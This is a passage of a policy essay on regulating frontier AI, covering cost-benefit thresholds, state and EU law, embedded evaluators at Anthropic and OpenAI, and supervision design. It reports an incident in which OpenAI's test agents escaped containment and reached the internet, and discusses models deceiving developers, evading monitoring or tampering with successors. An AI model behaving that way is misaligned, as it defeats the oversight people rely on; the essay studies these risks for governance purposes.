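In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments should use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to set policy on catastrophes, rather than arguments from the distant future, which would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today. For example, suppose extinction would prevent a quadrillion future lives. A measure that made it less likely by one in a billion would save a million lives on average, so a government that accepted this reasoning could justify nearly anything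 for a tiny reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates what reducing that risk is worth, counting only existing people. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's output per person. The United States gave up nearly 4% of its output to limit Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. That precedent shows that spending large sums to reduce AI risk is not absurd, though Jones doesn't think 4% was necessarily the right amount.

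How much to spend depends on how far the money reduces the risk, as well as on willingness to pay. In one rough version, Jones assumes that 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level, that the risk is 1%, and that a person's remaining life is worth 180 times their annual consumption. Multiplying these (0.01 × 0.01 × 180) gives spending of about 1.8% of national output. The fuller model, under its main assumptions, gives 15.8% a year. Most of the scenarios support spending at least 1%, but some support spending nothing, mainly those where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

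The objection therefore still applies when future generations are left out. The justified spending can still be enormous, and it depends on how effective that spending is, which nobody has measured. It helps to ask for a plausible mechanism before accepting a small probability, and to apply the same reasoning to the remedy. If a one-in-a-billion chance that AI ends civilisation counts, so does a one-in-a-billion chance that a global AI authority becomes a permanent tyranny.

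### Regulation can be hard to reverse

A more realistic worry is that government programmes often outlast the reasons for them. An agency acquires staff who want it to continue, and companies that have paid to comply may come to like rules that keep out competitors. The OECD notes that a policy's costs, like environmental damage, can be irreversible, so uncertainty may also be a reason to wait before regulating.

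Concentrated state power is the more serious concern. A government that can stop any frontier project has some say in who gets the most powerful AI, and it may favor itself. A measure meant to prevent one irreversible harm, the loss of control over AI, could then make another, entrenched power, more likely.

One reply is to add a sunset clause, under which a supervisor's powers expire after a set number of years unless the legislature renews them. Supporters of the agency then have to win a vote to keep it, rather than leaving opponents to win one to abolish it. But the powers might expire just when the country needed them, and the clause offers little protection against a government that its legislature no longer controls.

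Another reply is that governments can hold a power without using it much. The power to halt development that Bengio and colleagues proposed is one example, and GovAI similarly recommends monitoring high-stakes experiments and "building the option to shut them down if needed". A stop authority that officials use once in ten years places little burden on developers in the other nine. Officials could still abuse it, so a legislature might make each order expire within weeks and let the company appeal to a court. With such limits, supervision should be much easier to reverse than extinction or a leaked model.

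### How likely the harm has to be

These arguments don't give one probability above which governments should act, because the answer depends on what they propose to do. Let *C* be the yearly cost of a measure, *L* the loss in a catastrophe, and *r* the share of such catastrophes that the measure would prevent. The measure is worth its cost if the yearly probability of the catastrophe is more than

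p = C / (r × L)

In this example, a catastrophe kills a million people, so *L* is $10 trillion. The costs and shares in the table are invented for illustration.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Share of catastrophes prevented | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few hundred supervisors who rarely intervene | $1 billion | 10% | 0.1% |
| Supervision with frequent delays | $50 billion | 25% | 2% |
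| A halt to frontier development | $1 trillion | 80% | 12.5% |

The cheap regime is justified if a catastrophe would otherwise happen at least about once in a thousand years, while the halt is justified only if one would happen about every eight years. Even that threshold is too favorable to the halt, because it compares the halt with doing nothing instead of with the next best measure. Compared with supervision with frequent delays, the halt costs an extra $950 billion and prevents an extra 55% of catastrophes, so its break-even probability is about 17%.

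A larger catastrophe lowers all the thresholds in the table by the same factor. If it killed all 340 million or so Americans, the halt would break even at a probability of about 0.04% a year, which is still 125 times the probability the cheap regime needs. The case for a halt should also account for any lives advanced AI would have saved. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2028, and if Bostrom is right about what it could cure, the delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 9 percentage points to break even.

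There is no good estimate of the actual probability. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median answer for existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Spread evenly over 50 years, 5% is 0.1% a year, the threshold for the cheap regime. A catastrophe that killed a million people is presumably more likely than one that ended humanity, so this comparison may be too strict. But the survey records opinions about an unprecedented event, and expertise in building AI may not help much in predicting it.

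A modest probability is therefore enough to justify cheap supervision, if the supervision works. The first row assumes that supervisors would prevent 10% of catastrophes, which is as uncertain as the risk. If they would prevent only 1%, the break-even probability rises from 0.1% to 1% a year, and if they would prevent none, supervision is not justified at any probability.

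## What present law and voluntary checks already cover

Even cheap supervision is a waste of money if existing checks already do the same work. By late 2026, three American states had passed laws on frontier AI, the European Commission had gained powers over the most capable models, and Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. The case for new regulators rests on the premise that these checks still fail to deal with AI that acts on its own, improves quickly and could do irreversible harm.

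### The three state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, roughly the risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Each company decides how cautious its framework is but must then follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

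SB 53 applies well before release. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* explains that a developer's framework must address the risk that models circumvent oversight inside the company. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule it sets. Californian officials therefore already learn something about unreleased models, but they get the company's summary of its own assessment, and SB 53 gives them no right to go in and check it.

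Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the definition covers only events in which someone has already been hurt. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

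It is unclear whether OpenAI's Hugging Face incident met that definition. Nobody was injured, and the agents were being tested for hacking ability, not deception. But lawyers could dispute whether the agents deceived OpenAI and how much catastrophic risk their behaviour revealed. The deadline also runs from discovery. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in late May but did not make the connection until 20 July, so a report on 4 August, about ten weeks after the first signs, might have been on time.

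New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows California's law closely, but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. *New York RAISE Act*, published by The Paypers (2026), puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million. New York is also setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks, to oversee the law. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but the governor and legislature later agreed to drop the ban.

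Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Unlike the other two, it will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. This is the first such requirement in any state, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). An annual audit would be too slow to assess each new model, but it could still check whether the company follows its own procedures.

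### The European Union's stronger powers

The EU's AI Act gives officials considerably more authority. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, sets deadlines for these reports. For example, signatories must first report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved.

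These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order the provider to withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

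The Commission may soon use these powers. By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

The companies' best defence may be the Act's research exemption, which covers "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service. Some lawyers argue that this exempts internal tests, and OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion.

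The better argument against applying the exemption is that the Act requires providers to assess systemic risks that stem from a model's *development*, which would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. This argument is strongest for a model the company later sells. A weaker argument is that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach the real internet. But the Act defines such testing as something a company does deliberately to gather data, and an accidental escape doesn't fit that definition well.

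Under the Act's preamble, a model that a developer uses purely for internal processes does not count as being on the market, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that its AI research assistant qualifies. That gets harder to believe as AI does more of the research behind the company's products, and Anthropic's figure was already 26% in August. The Commission's powers are only four months old, so the courts have had little time to settle these questions.

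### Investigators and shareholders

Some older laws apply whether or not a model has been released. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate any unfair or deceptive business practice that affects consumers. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios.

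Officials can learn much more from these demands than from a published framework. For instance, they could compare what a company told customers about its safeguards with what its staff knew. But an investigation usually begins after something has gone wrong. The FTC would also have to show that a practice misled consumers or was likely to injure them, a standard poorly suited to a risky experiment with an unreleased model. It would normally need to complete a legal proceeding before it could force the company to stop.

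Company law may also apply. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose law requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting the most serious risks to them, and forbids them to knowingly ignore its warnings. Stanford Law School argues that this already exposes a board to lawsuits if it lets AI modify itself without asking for logs, human approval and regular reports.

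The threat of shareholder lawsuits against directors is probably modest. Shareholders have to give specific facts suggesting bad faith, which is much harder than showing carelessness. Delaware's courts dismissed such a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose products hackers had used to get into government networks. No court has yet applied the strictest version of directors' duty of oversight to self-improving AI. Shareholders may also care mainly about losses to the company, while most of the harm from a serious AI accident would fall on other people.

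### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The voluntary checks provide for more access to the companies than any of these laws. In September 2026, after the details of the Hugging Face incident became public, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" and cited bank supervisors as a precedent. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, soon promised the same. The companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

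Anthropic gave six employees of the evaluator METR company equipment, desks in its offices and access to its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, as Boero notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions. METR can disclose that Anthropic has made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR took no payment for its study of Anthropic's research but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny.

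This was a clear change from the earlier terms. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covered another part of the August report, relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing.

OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors on 16 November, but with narrower terms:

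- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out their task, which is to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone would notice.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of post-training that rewards successful outputs. It also has a preliminary agreement to test the company's monitoring.
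- **Transluce**, a non-profit laboratory, has six weeks from early December to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception.
- **Goodfire** will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

The terms differ between assessors, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its own in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access. It sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce takes no payment and can tell readers if redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report. But it cannot publish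 results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one.

Apollo's main restriction is that it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can verify it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches the team, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group called Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees.

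OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this sort of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Starting small is reasonable when a company is giving outsiders access to valuable secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents in August, though it believes nobody obtained sensitive information. Still, Transluce says its access is not "employee-like", so the programme does not yet match what Altman promised. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least every three months, and the programme does not meet that standard either.

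### What the access has yielded

The most useful result so far is Anthropic's public statement, in its August risk report, that AI was speeding up its research progress significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Doubling the pace is part of Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

METR also read the private version, which gave a central estimate of just under two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that the company had plausibly exceeded two overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

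This is consistent with METR's conclusion that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Anthropic's public statement was not exactly false, but an outsider who had only that statement would have come away more certain than the company itself was. Someone reading a framework under SB 53 is in roughly the same position as that outsider.

Readers of METR's separate study of the acceleration could check much less, because Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence. METR wrote that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what had been removed. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, and it listed the important evidence it could not discuss.

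Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a fair reason, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could make the problem worse. Evaluators with deeper access also see more that a company has good reason to keep secret, which helps explain why the older, weaker terms led to no redactions and the new ones led to many. An official supervisor could receive the same evidence in confidence and act on it, but the public would then have to trust the supervisor's judgment, as it now has to trust METR's.

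Access has also helped testers find weaknesses that the companies could fix. METR lists two exercises in 2026, one at each company, in which testers spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor internal agents. The testers found several new vulnerabilities each time.

Companies find some problems themselves, but not always quickly. Anthropic's August report disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping to make biological weapons had been off for some traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web reported that this affected 133 million contractor chats. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the problem. SB 53 was in force for the last few months of the gap, but the safety framework it requires companies to publish would not have shown that the filters were off.

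### How independent the evaluators are

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it worked from a research centre shared with some of those companies' employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would often have to give up the audit.

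The essay appeared in September, before METR's November reports. Those reports contain conclusions that Anthropic can't have entirely welcomed, which is some evidence of independence. METR had also raised about $71 million in commitments over the six months to August, so it isn't short of money, but six people is still a small team for a company of Anthropic's size. The complaint about authority seems correct, because METR can publish a warning but cannot make Anthropic act on it or continue to give METR access.

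### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026).

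The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

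Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because the relevant messages and rules are internal to the company. A developer needs to enforce confidentiality, particularly if it wants to give evaluators more access. But employees who see colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute about an evaluator may well become more careful about what they tell evaluators, whatever the real reason was.

SB 53 bars a developer from punishing safety staff for reporting a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. It does not list outside evaluators such as METR, so staff who report a danger to one are probably not protected.

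### The checks compared

The table compares these arrangements with what the first three premises seem to call for. The entries for RAISE and SB 315 describe laws that are not yet in force.

| Check | Reaches internal use? | Continuous information? | Can outsiders verify claims? | Can outsiders order a stop? | How fast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Yes, through company frameworks and summaries | No, summaries about every three months | Very little | No | 15 days after discovering an incident, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
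| RAISE Act (New York) | Yes, in much the same way | No | Very little | No | 72 hours for incidents |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Probably, where the company's framework does | No | Yes, through audits from 2028 | No | Once a year for audits |
| EU AI Act | Disputed | No, mostly on request | Yes, the Commission can evaluate models | Yes for models on the EU market, doubtful for others | Days for serious incidents, unknown for enforcement |
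| FTC | Yes, if consumers are misled or harmed | No | Yes, by subpoena | Usually only after a legal proceeding | Months or longer |
| METR at Anthropic | Yes | Largely, while access lasts | Yes, but the public sees little of the evidence | No | About 12 weeks from starting work to publishing |
| OpenAI's assessors | Yes, within an agreed scope | For pilots of limited length | Partly | No | Six weeks to four months for the Transluce and Apollo pilots |

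Nearly every column has a "yes" somewhere, but no row has a "yes" in every column. The people who can best see internal use have no legal power, and the officials who have it mostly learn what the company reports or what they know to ask for. Combining these arrangements doesn't quite solve this, because METR could perhaps alert the Commission to a problem, but only if its agreement with the company let it share what it knew.

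### The case for regulating uses

Some people think this patchwork is good enough, or soon will be. They would let existing agencies regulate how people use AI in each sector and leave the technology itself alone. British governments followed this approach for years. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces it from 2018 to a 2022 policy paper that said "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself".

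This approach has advantages. A medicines regulator can recognize a dangerous prescription, and a financial regulator an unfair loan, without understanding how a company trained the model involved. The same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, so rules about its use can be more precise than rules about its training. Rules about use also don't require anyone to decide which models count as frontier AI.

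Defenders of the patchwork can also argue that it is too early to judge. SB 53 is less than a year old, the New York and Illinois laws haven't taken effect, and the EU hasn't completed a case. METR's access led to an uncomfortable finding within three months. If a legislature creates a supervisor now, it will never know how much these measures would have achieved on their own.

Regulating uses can miss some of the worst risks, because they arise before there is a use for any sector's regulator to examine. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that severe loss of control may begin during internal use, for instance if a model tampers with its successor, and that even testing the finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. In that incident, OpenAI's agents were taking part in the company's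 own training and tests, which no health or financial regulator has any reason to inspect.

The British experience also counts against relying on this approach alone. The government acknowledged in 2021 that separate regulators might contradict one another or impose overlapping rules. According to Ritchie and colleagues, concern grew after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 that regulating uses might not be enough, and the government set up an institute to study frontier models. The party that won the 2024 election promised to regulate the development of these models, but Britain still has no such law. Ritchie and colleagues propose adding a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development while keeping the existing ones.

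### Gaps in enforcement and gaps in the law

So far, the gap in the Commission's oversight is mainly one of enforcement. The Commission has only just acquired its strong powers, and its investigations, if they go ahead, should show how much it can learn and how quickly. The research exemption could turn this into a gap in the law. If the companies' reading of it prevails, the Commission would have little authority over a model kept in-house until something went wrong outside the company.

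California's law also gives the attorney general an untested power to pursue a developer that breaks its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. But the state lacks a good way to detect such violations. METR compared Anthropic's public and private reports, and could do so only because Anthropic let it. More staff in the attorney general's office would help with cases that somebody uncovers, but would not by themselves give the state the access METR had.

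Other gaps would remain even if officials enforced every current law perfectly. No law gives anyone outside a developer a continuous view of how the developer uses its models internally. No state law lets an official pause a risky internal experiment, and the EU's power to take a model off the market is of little use against a model that was never released. If a model left to work over a weekend greatly improved its successor, California officials might learn of it only from a summary up to three months later.

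The premise that present law leaves a gap is therefore well supported for internal use of AI but fairly weak for released products, over which sector regulators, courts and the Commission already have considerable authority. Legislators could close part of the gap without creating a supervisor by giving embedded assessors a legal right of access, letting them pass confidential evidence to officials, and protecting employees who speak to them. A company could then no longer send away the assessors examining it, but someone else would still need the power to order a stop.

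## How a tailored regime would work

A law that closed these gaps would have to settle which companies officials supervise, what information officials can get, and what they can make a company do. The coverage rule has to keep working even though the technology changes quickly. The reporting rules have to cover what AI agents do without human direction, and inform officials before the information is out of date. The power to stop an activity matters most when the harm would be irreversible, because officials could otherwise wait and order a repair.

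### Which companies to supervise

A coverage trigger is the test that decides which developers a law applies to. SB 53 and the EU's AI Act both start from training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that legislators should instead base the trigger on characteristics of the company, such as how much it spends on AI research.

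Their main example is SB 1047, a bill covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which California's governor vetoed in 2024. No research showed that models become especially dangerous at that level. Supporters mostly treated it as a rough way to catch the generation after GPT-4. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering, and o1-mini, a much smaller version. o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Models of this type also do better when they have longer to think, but that extra computing happens when someone uses the model, so it isn't counted in the training total.

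Only the largest training runs now reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from Americans for Responsible Innovation. The threshold can still miss a small model that performs nearly as well.

Training compute is also hard to count. Runs often fail partway and restart, and developers use one model to generate training data for another. A legislature would have to decide whether to count the wasted compute and the data generation towards the total, and states might decide differently.

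Coverage is harder to decide when one model helps design another. Suppose a developer uses a covered model to discover a more efficient architecture, the basic layout of a neural network, and trains a successor with that architecture. If it is ten times as efficient, 2 × 10²⁵ operations might produce abilities that used to take 2 × 10²⁶. The successor would then be as capable as a covered model but fall below the threshold. The law could let the successor inherit coverage from the model that designed it. But Ball and Ramakrishnan ask what should happen if people or uncovered models contributed much of the design, and whether a third model designed by the second would inherit coverage too.

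With a company trigger, nobody has to answer these questions, because the law applies to everything the company does. The proposal's sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the last calendar year, or plans to this year. Supervisors could then also look at dangers that don't come from any single model, such as poor protection of an algorithm that a foreign government wants to steal, or hundreds of small models working together.

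Ball and Ramakrishnan compare banks with drug companies. Manufacturers rarely do anything that makes a drug more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense to regulate the drug. A bank's safe product can become risky overnight if the bank's processes fail, so regulators supervise the bank itself. Frontier AI seems closer to banking, since developers keep changing their models and the systems around them after release.

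Another possibility is to cover any model that shows a dangerous trait, such as a tendency to deceive its developer. This would give companies a reason not to look for such traits, and supervision would start only after the danger had appeared.

### Where spending triggers fail

A spending trigger measures effort, which is only loosely related to danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that highly dangerous abilities might spread to developers far behind the frontier, and they don't have a very good answer for that case. They worry less about companies splitting their research among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold, because courts already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and because so few developers are near the frontier that the trick would be obvious.

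Two current proposals set thresholds for both compute and money. ARI would cover developers that have trained or begun to train a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, also sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply to developers that, over three years and together with their affiliates, took in more than $50 million of revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

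A trigger that requires both compute and money exempts small companies, but it also misses any company that either test alone would miss. The table applies the three triggers to hypothetical companies.

| Company | $1 billion a year on research | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million a year on training | 10²⁶ operations, $1 billion over three years and $50 million of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spends $2 billion a year and has large sales, but trains only small, efficient models | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
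| Spends $2 billion a year, trains a very large model, uses it only internally and sells nothing | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Spends $80 million a year copying others' methods, and trains a small but dangerous model | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The company in the second row is the most troubling, because the speed premise is mostly about developers who keep their best models for research. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would have to report serious incidents, but it would be exempt from the annual audit and the regular reports on internal use until it had something to sell.

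Another weakness of the bill is that officials could only raise the thresholds, which they would review at least every two years. That prevents the law from spreading to ordinary companies as chips get cheaper. However, if better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, then after three years 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations would do what 10²⁶ does now, and officials could not lower the threshold. ARI would let the regulator adjust its compute threshold and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities.

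Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, says in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that linking the bill to research spending spares smaller innovators "unnecessary federal red tape". That is a good reason to set a high spending threshold, but not to require high revenue or a large training run as well. A law that applied to any company above *either* a compute or a spending threshold would cover the first two companies in the table. The third would need other measures, since no supervisor could station staff at every company of that size.

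### What developers would report

GovAI's September paper on the intelligence explosion recommends that companies report four indicators to the government: how far AI has automated their research, how fast their AI is progressing, how they divide their research spending, and whether and how they use AI in high-stakes research decisions. Each indicator needs a precise definition, and a company that knows the definition can adjust to it.

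Anthropic's figure of 26% for the extent of automation counts work that AI completed with only high-level supervision. A company that wanted a lower figure could have an employee glance at each result and click "approve". ARI would therefore rely on measures an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work in each category of research. Companies' own estimates, such as the number of human hours AI replaced, would only supplement these. Computing records are harder to manipulate than opinions about supervision, but they can still mislead, because one agent that designs the next training run may use very little computing power and matter more than a thousand agents that fix bugs.

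The pace of progress usually means the rise in benchmark scores over time, including the scores of unreleased models. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that such benchmarks may not reflect how much research AI has automated in practice, or what follows from it. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats measures of broad capability and tests of AI research skills as separate indicators, and it would make sense for companies to report both. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across reasonable methods, so a company could pick a convenient figure without lying. A regulator could prevent this by fixing the method in advance, though it would still have to replace tests as models outgrew them.

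Spending figures would help to show what is driving progress and whether safety work is keeping up. Chan and colleagues want data on whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. But much research serves both purposes. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could report the spending under either category. An auditor could at least check that the categories add up to the totals in the company's accounts, which would stop the company from counting the same money twice.

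The use of AI in high-stakes decisions is perhaps the hardest indicator to quantify. A regulator might list the decisions that count, such as changing a successor model's training or releasing a model, and require a record of each. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a record that a company starts before it acts, showing who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. The company would add the outcome later. A company could avoid the requirement by splitting a large decision into small ones that aren't on the list. A manager could also sign an AI-written summary and learn very little from it.

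ARI tries to define when human oversight is real. People must be able to intervene before AI agents' work feeds into other research, and must actually do so. The volume and speed of that work must leave reviewers time to assess each action, and reviewers must have enough information to do so. Review procedures must leave people in material control. Companies would report how much of the agents' work a person had examined.

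Suppose agents make 10,000 changes to a company's software in a day and staff examine 1% of them at random, or 100 changes. If one change in a hundred is faulty, the sample has about a 63% chance of including at least one faulty change. If only one change that day is faulty, the chance is 1%. Random checks are fairly good at finding common faults but would usually miss a single serious act, so a reviewer would also need to examine every change of certain kinds.

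ARI would have companies file these reports every quarter, and within four business days of discovering a material change in automation. This schedule is modeled on the reports that American public companies file for investors. Officials would probably hear by the end of the week about the model that greatly improved its successor over a weekend, rather than up to three months later, as under SB 53. Most of the filings would stay confidential. A company could not be punished simply for a truthful disclosure, so it would have less reason to avoid learning what it would have to report.

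Rosenbacke and colleagues would also have every developer publish how long it took to build and to check each generation of model. The purpose is to detect "review debt", the unresolved findings that a company carries from one generation into the next. They don't treat either number as a measure of safety, since the length of a review doesn't determine its quality. They expect companies to manipulate both numbers as soon as these matter, for instance by starting the build clock late or defining the review so narrowly that it always finishes on time. A supervisor would therefore control the clocks and keep the raw logs and timestamps, and someone other than the developer would define a completed review.

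### When supervisors use AI themselves

A team of twenty officials can't read everything that thousands of agents write, so supervisors will probably need AI to sort it. They then risk losing track of who is responsible for the result.

The Mills Review, published in 2026 by Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, examined AI's long-term effects on retail finance. In a passage that Reed and colleagues quote, it warned that delegating work to autonomous AI could leave a regulator unable to identify a responsible party, or the people in charge unable to exercise "meaningful human control". The warning is about firms, but a regulator that delegates its own reading to AI has the same difficulty. If an AI tool reports that a developer's logs look clean and an official accepts this without opening them, nobody has really supervised the developer. Reed and colleagues see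 a clear risk that people who formally make decisions will at some point begin to rubber-stamp what AI suggests.

A supervisor could limit this by using AI to choose what to read, but requiring an official to check the original records before making a finding. It could also plant known problems in sample logs to learn how often its tools miss them. The official's review also matters to developers, because a company ordered to stop should be able to argue with a person about the evidence. It can't do that if the only reason for the order is a program's high score.

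The best tools may also come from the companies under supervision. An official might then use a developer's model to look for faults in that developer's work, with little way to know whether the model was bad at finding them.

### From a question to an order

Like a bank examiner, an AI supervisor would mostly ask questions and give informal advice, and rarely issue orders. These milder steps would work partly because the company knows that stronger ones could follow.

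Rosenbacke and colleagues would have a supervisor take a concern to a named senior person at the developer, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The top of this process is a stop authority, the legal power to halt training, internal use or release. They would limit it to a short, published list of actions: starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain level of capability, or letting agents work outside a sealed test environment. Whoever held this power would not report to the chief executive. The developers would pay for the supervisors through a common fund that none of them controlled.

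A published list makes the power predictable, but a company that helped to write it might keep anything it planned to do off the list. Time limits could also be too long. If each step took a week, an order would arrive after about three weeks, but OpenAI's agents needed only days to build a new message board and reach Hugging Face. The supervisor would need a way to freeze a risky activity while the argument went on.

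Rosenbacke and colleagues don't think anyone has to wait for such a body. They ask every developer to answer three questions in public:

- Who inside the company can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside the company checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

To count, an answer must include a named person, a date, a number others can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested under observation. A company that has never tested its stop should say so. The requirement for a tested stop seems the most valuable. OpenAI could presumably have named someone with the authority to end its tests in May 2026, but the warning didn't reach people who understood it, a problem that a realistic drill might have exposed.

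A company could easily publish its answers next week, but it could also change them the week after. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this and treat publication as a first step, to be followed by a contract and then a law, while ARI would start with the law.

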